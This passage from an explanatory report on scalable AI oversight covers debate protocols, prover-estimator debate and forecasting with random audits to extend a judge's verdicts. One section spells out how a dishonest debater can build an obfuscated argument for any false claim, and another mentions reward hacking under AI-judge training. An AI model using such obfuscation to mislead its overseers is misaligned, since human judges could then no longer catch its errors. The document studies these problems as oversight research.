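| Made true claims that gave a misleading impression | The opponent can choose to debate whether the claims support the answer |
| Used a vague phrase and decided later what it meant | The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it used the phrase |
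| Kept returning to the same question so that the debate never ended | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next topic |

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the questions instead.

Barnes and Christiano also changed the rules for debates involving probabilities. They used a proper scoring rule and had debaters aim for a high average score rather than the most wins. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge simply picked whoever put more probability on what turned out to be true, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time.

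### Likely steps and a false conclusion

After these changes, Barnes and Christiano still couldn't fix one problem, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater could often make a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither side could find the faulty step.

Suppose a truck carries 1,000 sealed boxes. Its weight shows that exactly one is empty, but nobody knows which. The supplier claims that every box is full and supports this with 1,000 separate claims, one for each box. Each separate claim is 99.9% likely to be true, but the conclusion is certainly false. Someone who knew only the 99.9% figure and treated the boxes as independent would have given the conclusion a 37% chance.

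If the buyer has to say which box is empty, they will almost always pick a full one. The judge opens it, and the supplier appears to be right.

The buyer would normally show the judge the weight. In a physics debate, though, the evidence of an error may be an expert's feeling, after solving hundreds of problems, that this approach won't work, and a judge without that experience can't assess it. Suppose a second truck holds 1,000 full boxes, and a dishonest buyer insists that one is empty. The judge again hears that there is a fault somewhere, opens a box and finds it full, so the two cases look almost the same.

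Barnes and Christiano also show how to construct such an argument for any false claim. Call the claim F, and choose a statement A that is 50% likely to be true. The dishonest debater argues that

- A is true, and
- if A is true, then F is true.

Together, the statements "A" and "if A, then F" prove F. In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, the "if" statement is false if A is true, and the first statement is false if A is not. Exactly one of the two statements is therefore false, but the debaters can't tell which.

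The debater can defend each statement in the same way, using a new statement that is 50% likely to be true. To defend A, for example, they choose B and argue that both B and "if B, then A" are true. There are now four statements, one of which is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024, each 99.9% likely to be true. A judge would have to check 512 of them to have an even chance of finding the false one.

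Honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano mapped parts of two of them and found about 30 steps in each with less than half the tree expanded. At the ends of the branches, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which is hard for people who are new to the subject.

As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and a good physicist might spot some of them. Still, the results are a serious warning, because people found this strategy using ordinary language and no special mathematics.

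Barnes and Christiano believe the problem may limit iterated amplification too. A person could split a question into parts, some of which the model can't answer, and the model would answer those anyway. The resulting tree may look sound until somebody expands all of it. They concluded that we can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search for mistakes, or if its conclusion would still hold with several steps wrong.

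### Putting probabilities on the parts

One possible solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can check, so that the honest side can point to any gap. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose *prover-estimator debate*. The prover splits the claim into parts, and its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The estimator no longer has to find the faulty step.

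1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true. The more probability the estimator puts on the prover's answer, the larger the prover's small starting reward is on average.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how their truth is related.
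4. The software works out what these imply about the claim that the prover has just split. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses points.
5. The prover picks one part, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that part as the claim.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimate was from that verdict.

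In the truck example, the supplier is the prover and splits the load into ten pallets, then one pallet into ten crates, and one crate into ten boxes. An honest estimator who knows only that one box is empty can give these probabilities:

| Claim | Estimator's probability |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 boxes are full | 0% |
| This pallet of 100 boxes is full | 90% |
| This crate of ten boxes is full | 99% |
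| This box is full | 99.9% |

The figures are consistent at every level, so the prover can't gain from a contradiction. A prover who says that 99.9% is too low gains 0.001 points 999 times in 1,000 when the judge opens the last box, and loses 0.999 points the other time, which averages to zero. The starting reward is also zero, because the estimator gave the prover's answer a probability of zero. A prover who admitted that one box was empty would have received the full starting reward.

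The estimator forecasts what a careful person would conclude about many claims, although the person examines only one of them. The protocol therefore uses probability estimates within a decomposition to measure how much doubt each part deserves before anyone has checked it.

### When the guarantee holds

The protocol struggles with the truck that has no empty boxes. A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities as before. The honest prover says that they are too low, and the judge finds a full box. Because the estimate is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, the estimator is barely penalised for denying a true claim.

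To deal with this, the protocol makes rewards larger in later rounds. How much larger depends on the argument's *stability*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say an argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the mistakes are related. When a claim has ten parts that must all be true, ρ is 10. The dishonest estimator then deprives the prover of a starting reward of 1/10,000 but loses 1/1,000 when the judge opens the box. The estimator still does better by being honest, but the amounts are tiny. After three splits, training would need about 10³ = 1,000 debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than opening every box.

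Arguments that rest on a lot of separate evidence do much better. Suppose 800 of 1,200 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. To overturn this, about 200 of the 800 favourable studies would have to be wrong. An estimator who denied the claim would therefore have to give each favourable study, on average, a 25% chance of being wrong. Judges who checked some of these studies would soon expose such large doubts. Here ρ is 1/0.25 = 4, even though the claim depends on hundreds of studies.

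The main theorem says that an honest prover can earn a guaranteed average reward, whatever the estimator does, under these conditions:

- The question splits, level by level, into claims that a person can judge, and the person judges them correctly.
- The prover knows the right answer to every part that the debate might reach.
- The prover's argument is stable at every split.

The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't need the last two conditions. For any prover strategy, some estimator that needs only modestly more computation leaves the prover worse off, on average, for giving wrong answers. So an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but doesn't reward the prover for lying.

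This is progress because the honest side no longer has to solve an impossible problem to avoid losing. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one, so it rejects both, whereas Barnes and Christiano wanted a way to tell them apart. Mathematical proofs are an important case of unstable arguments, since one bad step can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematical parts of an argument and debate could handle the rest.

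There are other gaps between the theorem and a working system:

- The estimator's computation grows very quickly with the number of parts. The formula includes a factor of 2³𐞥 for *q* parts, which is 512 for three parts and over a billion for ten.
- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one needs the correct answers. Ordinary training would have to find the estimator some other way.
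- The guarantee applies to average rewards over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular one.
- The estimator in the proof can draw on the prover's own abilities. A prover that is much more capable than the estimator could make arguments the theorem doesn't cover.
- If people consistently misjudge some kinds of claim, the prover can lead the debate towards those claims.

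The theorem's original version defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version of the paper lists them as co-authors.

### The first tests

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and stronger models stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned from the stronger models' verdicts on the smaller claims, and the prover learned from rewards based on the debates.

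Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. In one published debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the main claim, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

Guan and Hou argue that the cause is a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what this kind of training can learn, and that scale alone doesn't explain it, but their experiment can't establish this. They mostly used a model with one billion parameters, and their largest had eight billion, far fewer than the models developers would want to supervise. If a prover can't write a relevant sub-claim, the estimator has nothing sensible to assess. They also used shallow trees and didn't test arguments with hidden flaws. They say their results don't refute the protocol.

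Simpler forms of debate have done better. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training models on maths problems with another model as the judge. When a single model trained on the judge's ratings, the ratings kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, accuracy rose along with the ratings. Accuracy could be measured because the correct answers were available, which they wouldn't be for the judgements that debate is meant to help with.

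In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with having one model argue for an answer unopposed, using problems in code, logic and maths. Debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, so even a well-designed debate may be of little use to someone who knows too little about the subject to follow the last step.

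## How can forecasts extend one judge's verdicts to many cases?

Prover-estimator debate uses forecasts on the parts of a split question, but forecasts can also extend a judge's verdicts without a debate or splitting the question. In 2018, Ozzie Gooen, a developer of forecasting software, proposed a general method for this, which he called *prediction-augmented evaluation*. The paper reviewer in the earlier examples comes from his proposal.

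In Gooen's example, a reviewer marks papers from 1 to 10 but can't keep up with her field. Over a month, a group of forecasters predicts her marks for 100 papers, giving a probability for each possible mark. The organiser then draws ten of the papers at random for the reviewer to mark. Her marks settle the forecasts on those ten, and the combined forecasts serve as estimates for the other 90. After several batches, anyone can see how accurate each forecaster has been and how much weight to give their forecasts.

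The method therefore needs a judge, a set of items, some forecasters, and *audits*, in which the judge fully examines the items drawn. Gooen would prefer the judge to be an organisation, because one person may not be around to finish the reviews they promised. The items should be similar enough that forecasters can learn from one audit how the judge will assess the next item. The forecasters are people at first, and models could later learn to do the job.

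Gooen distinguishes two benefits. *Scaling* means estimating the marks the reviewer would give to papers she never reads. *Amplification*, as he uses the word, means improving the reviewer's own work, for example by giving her the forecasters' summaries and the mistakes they have found. He expects scaling to matter more, especially early on. Scaling also lets the reviewer be more thorough, because she reads fewer papers. If she used to spend four hours on each paper, she can now spend forty on each one drawn for review.

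### Why random audits keep forecasters honest

*[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, which describes a 2019 trial of the method, explains that forecasters have a reason to give their best forecast on every paper if they don't know which ten the reviewer will examine. If they knew, they could ignore the other 90.

A proper scoring rule still encourages honest forecasts when most of them are never scored. Suppose the reviewer audits each paper with probability *a*, and a forecaster who reports the probability *q* expects to score *S*(*q*) if the audit happens. Their expected score is then *a* × *S*(*q*). Because the report doesn't affect *a*, the same report has the highest expected score whether the reviewer audits every paper or one in a thousand.

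The table uses the logarithmic score and the earlier example of the forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of a mark of 8 or higher. An unaudited paper scores zero.

| Probability reported | Expected score if she audits every paper | Expected score if she audits one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.100 |
| 70% | −0.88 | −0.088 |
| 90% | −1.10 | −0.110 |
| 99% | −2.00 | −0.200 |

Paying forecasters for agreeing with each other may not remove the need for audits. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this idea for students who grade each other's essays. Students can agree without reading carefully if they all base their grades on something obvious, such as length. Gao and colleagues proved that no general-purpose scheme based only on the students' reports can guarantee that careful, honest grading earns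 every student the highest reward.

They recommend a simpler scheme in which a teaching assistant grades a random share of the essays. Students get a larger reward for agreeing with those grades and a fixed reward for the essays the assistant doesn't grade. This needs fewer trusted grades than a large set of schemes that also reward agreement between students. They had already used such a scheme in a large class over three years and found that it worked well.

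### What rare audits cost

Rare audits don't give forecasters a reason to lie, but they can leave too little reward to justify careful work. In the table above, reporting 70% instead of 50% is worth 0.12 points if the reviewer audits every paper and only 0.012 points if she audits one in ten. To keep the same incentive, the organiser has to pay ten times as much per point.

Suppose reading a paper properly takes $20 worth of a forecaster's time, so the better forecast has to earn an extra $20 on average. For simplicity, assume it earns the same extra amount in every audit.

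| Share of papers audited | Extra payment after an audit | Chance of no extra payment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $20 | 0% | $0 |
| One in ten | $200 | 90% | $60 |
| One in a hundred | $2,000 | 99% | $199 |

The organiser's average bill is the same in each row, but the forecaster's income depends much more on luck when audits are rare. If each paper has a separate 1% chance of an audit, someone who reads 100 papers has a 37% chance of earning nothing extra. Forecasters who dislike this risk may want higher average pay, or may forecast less confidently to avoid large losses.

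Long before Gooen, the economist Robin Hanson described a similar trade in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990). He suggested letting people bet on scientific questions and using part of the money to pay a judge. Suppose people have bet $10 on a question and the judge charges $5, but the rules allow only 10% of the money, or $1, to go towards judging. The organiser then gambles the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If the gamble succeeds, every bet is worth five times as much, and 10% of the money covers the judge's fee. If it fails, the bets are worthless and nobody needs a verdict. For the people betting, this *audit lottery* works like auditing one question in five and multiplying the payments by five.

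Proper scoring also works only if the organiser can collect forecasters' losses. Suppose the organiser pays $1 for each point a forecaster scores above a 50% forecast and charges $1 for each point below it. If our forecaster honestly reports 70%, they gain 49 cents when the mark is 8 or higher and lose 74 cents when it is lower, for an average gain of 12 cents. If the organiser can't collect losses, the honest report earns 34 cents on average, while claiming to be certain that the mark will be 8 or higher earns 70 cents.

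The organiser could pay everyone a fixed fee large enough to cover their losses, but people might then sign up for the fee and enter random forecasts. This problem is manageable in a small group whose members the organiser knows, as in the 2019 trial, but harder to manage on a website that anyone can join.

### Paying for improvements

Several forecasters may have the same information about a paper, and the organiser would rather not pay for it twice. *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (2023) recounts that in 2003 Hanson proposed paying each forecaster the difference between their score and the previous forecast's score, so anyone who copies the previous forecast earns nothing and anyone who makes it worse has to pay.

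| Forecast that the mark will be 8 or higher | Points if it is | Points if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| The first forecaster moves it from 50% to 70% | +0.49 | −0.74 |
| The second moves it from 70% to 80% | +0.19 | −0.58 |
| Total | +0.68 | −1.32 |

The 70% forecast cancels out of the total, which depends only on the starting and final forecasts. If the starting forecast is 50%, the organiser can never award more than one point in total on this question, however many people take part. A new forecaster can't change the previous forecast, so subtracting its score doesn't affect which report is best. Anyone who makes a single forecast therefore still does best by reporting honestly.

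This arrangement is equivalent to a market in which people trade with software called an *automated market maker*. The software sells one kind of share that pays $1 if the mark is 8 or higher, and another that pays $1 if it is lower. When it has sold *x* of the first kind and *y* of the second, buyers have paid a total of

log₂(2ˣ + 2ʸ) − 1 dollars.

Both kinds of share start at 50 cents. Buying one kind raises its price, and the price of the first kind is the current forecast.

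To move that price from 50 to 70 cents, a forecaster buys 1.222 shares for 73.7 cents. If the mark is 8 or higher, the shares pay $1.222, for a profit of 48.5 cents. If the mark is lower, the forecaster loses the 73.7 cents. These amounts match the first row of the table, with each point worth a dollar. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) shows that a broad class of proper scoring rules can be turned into market makers in this way.

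Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, extend the market to cases where the organiser will learn the outcome of only some questions. If each paper has a one-in-ten chance of an audit, a winning share pays $10 if the paper is audited and nothing otherwise. A forecaster who puts the probability at 70% and buys the same 1.222 shares still expects to gain about 12 cents on average, but has a 7% chance of gaining $11.49 and a 93% chance of losing 74 cents.

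The market's one clear advantage is that forecasters pay in advance, so the organiser never has to collect a debt. But Gooen doubted that formal markets would suit his method, because he wanted forecasts on thousands of questions and had not seen anyone subsidise markets well for even a few dozen useful ones. He thought people would need less effort to state a probability and move on, which Hanson's scoring also allows.

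Paying forecasters for improvements also discourages them from helping each other. Someone who points out a flaw in a paper makes everyone else's forecasts better, which leaves less room to improve on them. This is a problem if the reviewer hopes to learn from the forecasters' research. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* suggests showing a comment to a random half of the forecasters and paying its writer according to how much better that half forecasts than the other.

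### When the judge chooses what to examine

If the reviewer chooses papers based on their forecasts, forecasters can influence which of their forecasts will count. Drawing papers at random prevents this, although she might prefer to spend her time on the papers with the highest forecasts or the ones whose forecasts she finds hardest to believe.

Suppose the reviewer will examine only one of two papers, whichever has the higher forecast chance of getting at least an 8. Paper A is at 60%, and a forecaster thinks that is correct. Paper B is at 20%, but the forecaster has found evidence that it should be at 55%. If they honestly move B to 55%, the reviewer still examines A, and they earn nothing. If they move B to 61%, she examines B, and they expect to earn

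0.55 × log₂(0.61 ÷ 0.20) + 0.45 × log₂(0.39 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.42 points.

So forecasters score better by exaggerating than by being honest. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes the same problem for anyone who always follows advice and sees only the result of the option they choose, because the advice then determines which result they see. Wang and Pfeiffer note that always choosing the option with the highest forecast can reward misreporting under any scoring rule.

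Even if forecasters did not exaggerate, they would concentrate on the papers they expected the reviewer to choose. Their forecasts on the other papers would get worse, and she would have no audits to show this.

Fortunately, the reviewer doesn't have to give every paper the same chance. Wang and Pfeiffer explain that forecasters stay honest if every item has some chance of being examined and the organiser divides each payment by that chance. For example, she could give ten disputed papers a 55% chance each and the other 90 a 5% chance each. On average, she would still audit ten papers:

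10 × 0.55 + 90 × 0.05 = 10.

The organiser would multiply payments by about 1.8 for the disputed papers and by 20 for the others. If a forecaster makes a paper look more disputed, an audit becomes more likely but the payment for it shrinks in proportion, so the expected payment doesn't change.

This is better than a simple draw or a free choice, because the reviewer can spend over half her time on the disputed papers without giving anyone a reason to lie. She can also examine any other paper she likes, as long as the result doesn't affect anybody's pay.

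### Estimating an average from ten audits

Random audits have a second use, which is to correct the forecasts. Say the forecasters go on to cover 5,000 papers and predict an average mark of 6.2. The reviewer audits ten papers drawn at random, and her marks are on average 0.4 lower than the forecasts for those papers. The best estimate of the average mark she would give all 5,000 is then

6.2 − 0.4 = 5.8.

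Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version of this method for combining many predictions with a few trusted measurements. For averages, the method is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. Its estimates have no systematic error even if the forecasts do, because the audits measure how far off the forecasts are, whatever made the forecasters too generous.

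The forecasts make the estimate more precise if they are close to the reviewer's marks. For example, her marks might have a standard deviation of 2.0, while the differences between her marks and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.0.

| Method | Standard error with ten audits | 95% interval | Audits needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 2.0 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.63 | About ±1.2 | 100 |
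| Audits and forecasts | 1.0 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.32 | About ±0.6 | 25 |

The full formula for the second row includes another term for the limited number of forecasts, but that term is negligible with 5,000 forecasts. If auditing a paper takes forty hours, needing 25 audits instead of 100 would save the reviewer 3,000 hours. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the number of trusted measurements. It also warns that researchers who treat predictions as real measurements will plan for too few trusted measurements.

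Bad forecasts can make the estimate less precise than one based on the audits alone. If the forecasts varied as much as the marks but were unrelated to them, the standard error would rise to 0.89. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight to give the forecasts. A weight of one uses them fully, and a weight of zero ignores them.

The forecasts in the example make ten audits as informative as forty, but forecasts that good may be rare. Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, used this approach to evaluate AI systems with a few human labels and many labels from a model. In their experiments with GPT-4, adding the model's labels increased the effective number of human labels by up to 50%, so ten human labels were at best as informative as fifteen.

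A good estimate of the average also gives little information about any one paper. The reviewer's mark would still typically differ from a corrected forecast by about one point, so a paper with a forecast of 7 could easily get a 6 or an 8. The method is therefore much better for judging whether a field's work has improved than for choosing which paper should win a prize.

The calculation also depends on how the reviewer chooses papers. If she picks ones that look overrated, the average correction will be too large for the rest. If she draws papers at random but with unequal chances, the organiser can correct for this by giving more weight to those that were less likely to be drawn.

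### How does this compare with iterated amplification?

Gooen noticed that his method resembles iterated amplification, and most of the parts do correspond.

| Part | Iterated amplification | Prediction-augmented evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow judgement | A person answers with help from copies of a model | The reviewer examines a paper, perhaps with help from forecasters' research |
| Fast substitute | A model learns to give the same answers | Forecasters or a model learn to predict her marks |
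| Feedback | The assisted person's answers or ratings | Her marks on the audited papers |
| Splitting the question | Essential | Optional |
| Another round | The person uses the improved model to reach better answers | Usually none |

Predicting the reviewer's mark corresponds to distillation, but Ought limits this comparison to the early rounds, when the person being predicted has little help. In later rounds, the model would have to predict the answers of a person with much more capable assistants.

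The forecasters' research corresponds to amplification. If the forecasters have already done the 24 hours of work on each paper that can be delegated, the reviewer could audit 25 papers in the time that ten used to take, or keep to ten and examine each more deeply. She would have to be careful, though, because forecasters who know she reads their comments have a reason to argue for the marks they predicted.

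One commenter on the 2019 trial asked whether the method was amplification in more than a trivial sense. A busy researcher could instead hire ten assistants and pay them according to the quality of their reports, since judging research is usually easier than doing it. She could then reward assistants for explaining something clearly or telling her that she was biased, whereas forecasters earn money only by predicting what she will conclude.

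This is a good argument for hiring assistants when the reviewer has time to read their reports. She doesn't have time to read reports on 5,000 papers. The forecasting method needs no more audits as the number of papers grows, provided the organiser can afford the larger payments. So the objection weakens Gooen's claim about amplification more than his claim about scaling.

Unlike iterated amplification, forecasting doesn't require anyone to split the question. A forecaster might predict the reviewer's mark from the authors' earlier work or the sample size, without examining the argument. Such forecasts can be accurate, but they can't help the reviewer judge a paper that is too hard for her.

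Second, the process usually stops after one round. To continue it, the forecasters would have to learn, with each batch, to predict the better marks the judge gives when she uses their research. Otherwise, their forecasts can at best match the marks she already gives.

### Judges in the distant future

Hanson's proposals for rating scientific work include repeated rounds of judging. In *How To Fund Prestige Science* (2018), he suggested giving every paper a small chance of being evaluated by historians about 30 years later. They would rank it against other papers of its time, considering how important, original and well supported it was, and how much influence it could have had if more people had paid attention. Several groups would rank each paper separately, and the middle ranking would count.

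People would trade on these rankings in the meantime, and universities and journals could use the prices as estimates of which work deserves recognition. A trader wouldn't have to wait 30 years to make money, because they could sell their position to somebody else, as people do with long-term bonds.

The historians would be audited too, each with perhaps a one-in-three chance that another generation would re-evaluate their work 30 years later. Traders would bet on whether the two generations would agree. Each generation would know more than the last about which ideas had turned out to be useful. This resembles the repeated improvement in iterated amplification, but the improvement comes from time and new discoveries rather than from help with the judgement.

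A later version, *Intellectual Prestige Futures*, moves the evaluation further into the future and suggests examining perhaps 1% of researchers. Compound interest would pay for the work. Large American companies' shares returned an average of 7% a year after inflation from 1871 to 2021, and at that rate one untaxed dollar grows to $1 million in 204 years. At 3%, it would grow to only about $400.

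Scientists could also learn which features raise a paper's price and use questionable methods to produce them, as a reader warned in a comment on *More Academic Prestige Futures*. Hanson replied that academics already do this with existing measures of prestige, so the market might still be an improvement. His comparison with current practice is reasonable, but mistakes could last a long time if traders had to wait decades for the first verdicts.

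Hanson suggests a test that wouldn't take decades. Funders could hire separate teams of historians to rank randomly chosen scientific work from 30 to 300 years ago, then see how closely the teams agree and how much effort that takes. If careful teams ranked the same work very differently, today's forecasters would have little hope of predicting what future historians will say.

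## How well can careful research be predicted?

Forecasts can replace most of a reviewer's work only if somebody can predict her verdicts without repeating that work. In 2018, Evans and colleagues tested a simple version of this by asking whether an algorithm could use people's quick guesses to predict what one of them would say after thinking for longer.

### From a quick guess to a slower one

The volunteers in the study did two tasks. In one, called "Fermi comparisons", they judged how likely it was that one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. One question was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Moscow has more than 12 million people, so the statement is false if the angle is more than 1.25 degrees. The hands are clearly further apart than that at 1:45, so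 there is no need to work out the exact angle.

In the other task, the volunteers judged political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated, such as the claim that a congressman had voted to spend $3 billion on a jet engine nobody wanted. They could search the web for this task.

Everyone gave a quick first probability and then had two chances to revise it.

| | Fermi | Politifact |
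|---|---|---|
| Time for the fast answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for the medium answer | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Extra time for the slow answer | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| Judgements collected | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

More than 800 people gave over 25,000 judgements in total. The algorithms had to predict each person's slow answer, whether or not it was correct. Several used collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations, which predicts someone's rating from the ratings of similar people. The table gives the average squared error, so lower numbers are better.

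| Prediction method | Politifact | Fermi |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Collaborative filtering with a neural network | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Collaborative filtering with nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| Collaborative filtering with matrix factorisation | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Bayesian regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Look up the truth and predict people's average answer | 0.112 | 0.111 |
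| Look up the truth and predict that everyone is certain of it | 0.242 | 0.216 |

The last row shows that predicting people's judgements is different from predicting the truth. People often stayed unsure, so a method that used the correct answers as its predictions did worse than one that always predicted 50%. For example, if someone gives a true claim a 60% chance, a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.01, while a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.16.

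The best algorithm reduced the error by 29% on Fermi questions and 10% on political claims, compared with always guessing 50%. In the hardest test, the researchers hid 97% of the slow answers in the training data, and the best method still reduced the error by 19% on Fermi questions and 7% on political claims. This supports the idea that quick guesses can replace many slow judgements. But the regression didn't use the question's wording or the identity of the person answering, so it couldn't predict answers to a question that nobody had tried.

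Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test of the idea, for three reasons:

- Fast and slow answers were too similar. The slow ones were more accurate, but by less than the researchers had hoped.
- Differences between people were hard to tell apart from noise. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer in each task, and the best two-thirds may all have been equally skilled.
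- The algorithms couldn't make use of what the questions said. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, they had too little text to learn which ones people would find hard.

The last problem is probably much smaller now, because language models start with a lot of general knowledge. Ought has left the data and code online, so someone could repeat the comparison with a current model. The first problem would remain, because no one could spend more than eight minutes on a question. Evans and colleagues also started a third task that was closer to the paper reviewer's work, in which researchers judged how useful machine-learning papers were for their own research. Too few volunteers took part to make the results usable.

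### Ten claims from a history book

The 2019 trial of Gooen's method used longer research and human forecasters. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* calls it an exploration, because the organisers tested several ideas at once and made some decisions along the way.

The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", in which she tests whether a book is reliable by investigating some of its claims. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She rated the importance of each claim from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on an initial estimate of how likely it was to be true.

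Nineteen forecasters, mostly recruited through a mailing list for people interested in forecasting, then predicted what Van Nostrand would conclude after researching each claim for about 45 minutes. They received a fixed fee and a bonus for doing better than the group's combined forecast, and they explained their reasoning in comments. Van Nostrand drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours investigating them.

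Her verdicts were ranges of probabilities. For example, she might think a claim was about 80% likely to be true, but that ten more hours of research could move her estimate anywhere between 60% and 90%. The forecasters had to predict the whole range and how likely each part was.

The forecasters predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions far better than her own initial three-minute estimates did. The average of their forecasts earned a logarithmic score of about −0.5, roughly equivalent to putting 70% on the right answer, while her estimates scored about −4, roughly equivalent to 5%.

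She also checked whether her verdicts were stable by spending three more hours on each of two randomly chosen claims and rereading her notes on the others a week later. The organisers judged her highly consistent. This matters because verdicts that change from week to week are hard to forecast.

### Were the forecasts worth their cost?

The organisers estimated that getting a combined forecast on a claim cost 20% more than having Van Nostrand research it. They counted the value of everyone's time except their own work in running the trial. For each dollar, the forecasters provided about 72% or 73% as much information as she did. Together, these figures imply that the forecasts gave about 87% of the improvement that her research gave.

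On those numbers, anyone who could hire more of Van Nostrand's time should have done so. But most of the forecasters' improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. If all 19 forecasters cost the same and the first two provided only half of the total improvement, two forecasters would have cost about 13% as much as Van Nostrand and provided about 43% as much improvement, or more than three times as much per dollar.

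An organiser couldn't count on repeating this result, because on most claims the first person to forecast was also one of the best forecasters in the trial. Later forecasters could see the earlier predictions and may have stayed close to them, so the trial doesn't show what they would have contributed if they had gone first.

The organisers suggest another explanation, which is that the first few forecasts helped mainly by making the combined forecast less confident. Logarithmic scoring penalises overconfidence so heavily that this can improve the score a lot without any research. For example, an estimate that puts 0.1% on the range where the verdict falls scores about −10. Averaging it with a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over ten ranges raises that 0.1% to about 5%, and the score to −4.3.

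A fairer test would have compared the forecasters with Van Nostrand's first estimates, widened by a fixed formula. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning about British history and how much from admitting uncertainty.

### Weaknesses of the trial

Before the main trial, the organisers ran two smaller ones with about a tenth as much forecasting effort. The combined forecasts in those trials predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts poorly, according to *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. The extra effort may explain the better result in the main trial, but one success in three trials is weaker evidence than a success in a single trial would be.

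After the main trial, the organisers added a comparison group of workers from Positly, an online recruitment platform. They scored about −4, no better than Van Nostrand's initial estimates. However, they put in less effort, didn't know who would judge the claims, and didn't use the more flexible ways of entering a forecast, which help people avoid large losses. The result doesn't show that ordinary people are bad at this task, since few people could predict the opinions of a judge they hadn't heard of.

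Many of the recruited forecasters also came from the same intellectual circles as Van Nostrand, and a reader pointed out that they might share her biases. Shared biases would help them predict her verdict even when it was wrong.

Forecasters could also influence the verdicts. Before Van Nostrand began her research, the organisers gave her the forecasters' comments with the predictions and opinions removed. One forecaster had written that the claim about Britain's legal climate seemed more likely true than not, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had limited the monarch's power. Van Nostrand saw only the historical part of this comment.

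This filtering removed the forecaster's conclusion but kept the evidence chosen to support it. Forecasters who believe a claim will probably supply more evidence in its favour, so their comments could move the verdict towards their predictions. After reaching her verdicts, Van Nostrand saw the full comments and forecasts and changed none of them. That is mildly reassuring about the influence of the predictions, but she had already used the evidence. The organisers proposed testing the method on questions with known answers and hiding the comments from the judge.

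Van Nostrand thought the comments had saved her between zero and sixty minutes per claim, but she didn't keep records that would allow a better estimate. If the true average was near the top of that range, the forecasters' research would have been worth much more than the cost calculation suggests.

Eight verdicts by one person on one book are a very small sample. The 95% confidence intervals for the recruited forecasters and the crowdworkers overlapped for 80% to 90% of the trial. The trial shows that a group can sometimes predict a careful researcher's conclusions well, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with another judge or subject.

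### Is this more than delegation?

The commenter who compared the method with hiring ten assistants also objected that it rewards forecasters mainly for information that other forecasters lack but that the judge will discover. Suppose a forecaster finds a rare document showing that a claim is false. If Van Nostrand won't find it during her research, her verdict won't reflect it, and the forecaster may lose money by relying on it. If everyone can easily find the document, knowing about it gives the forecaster no advantage.

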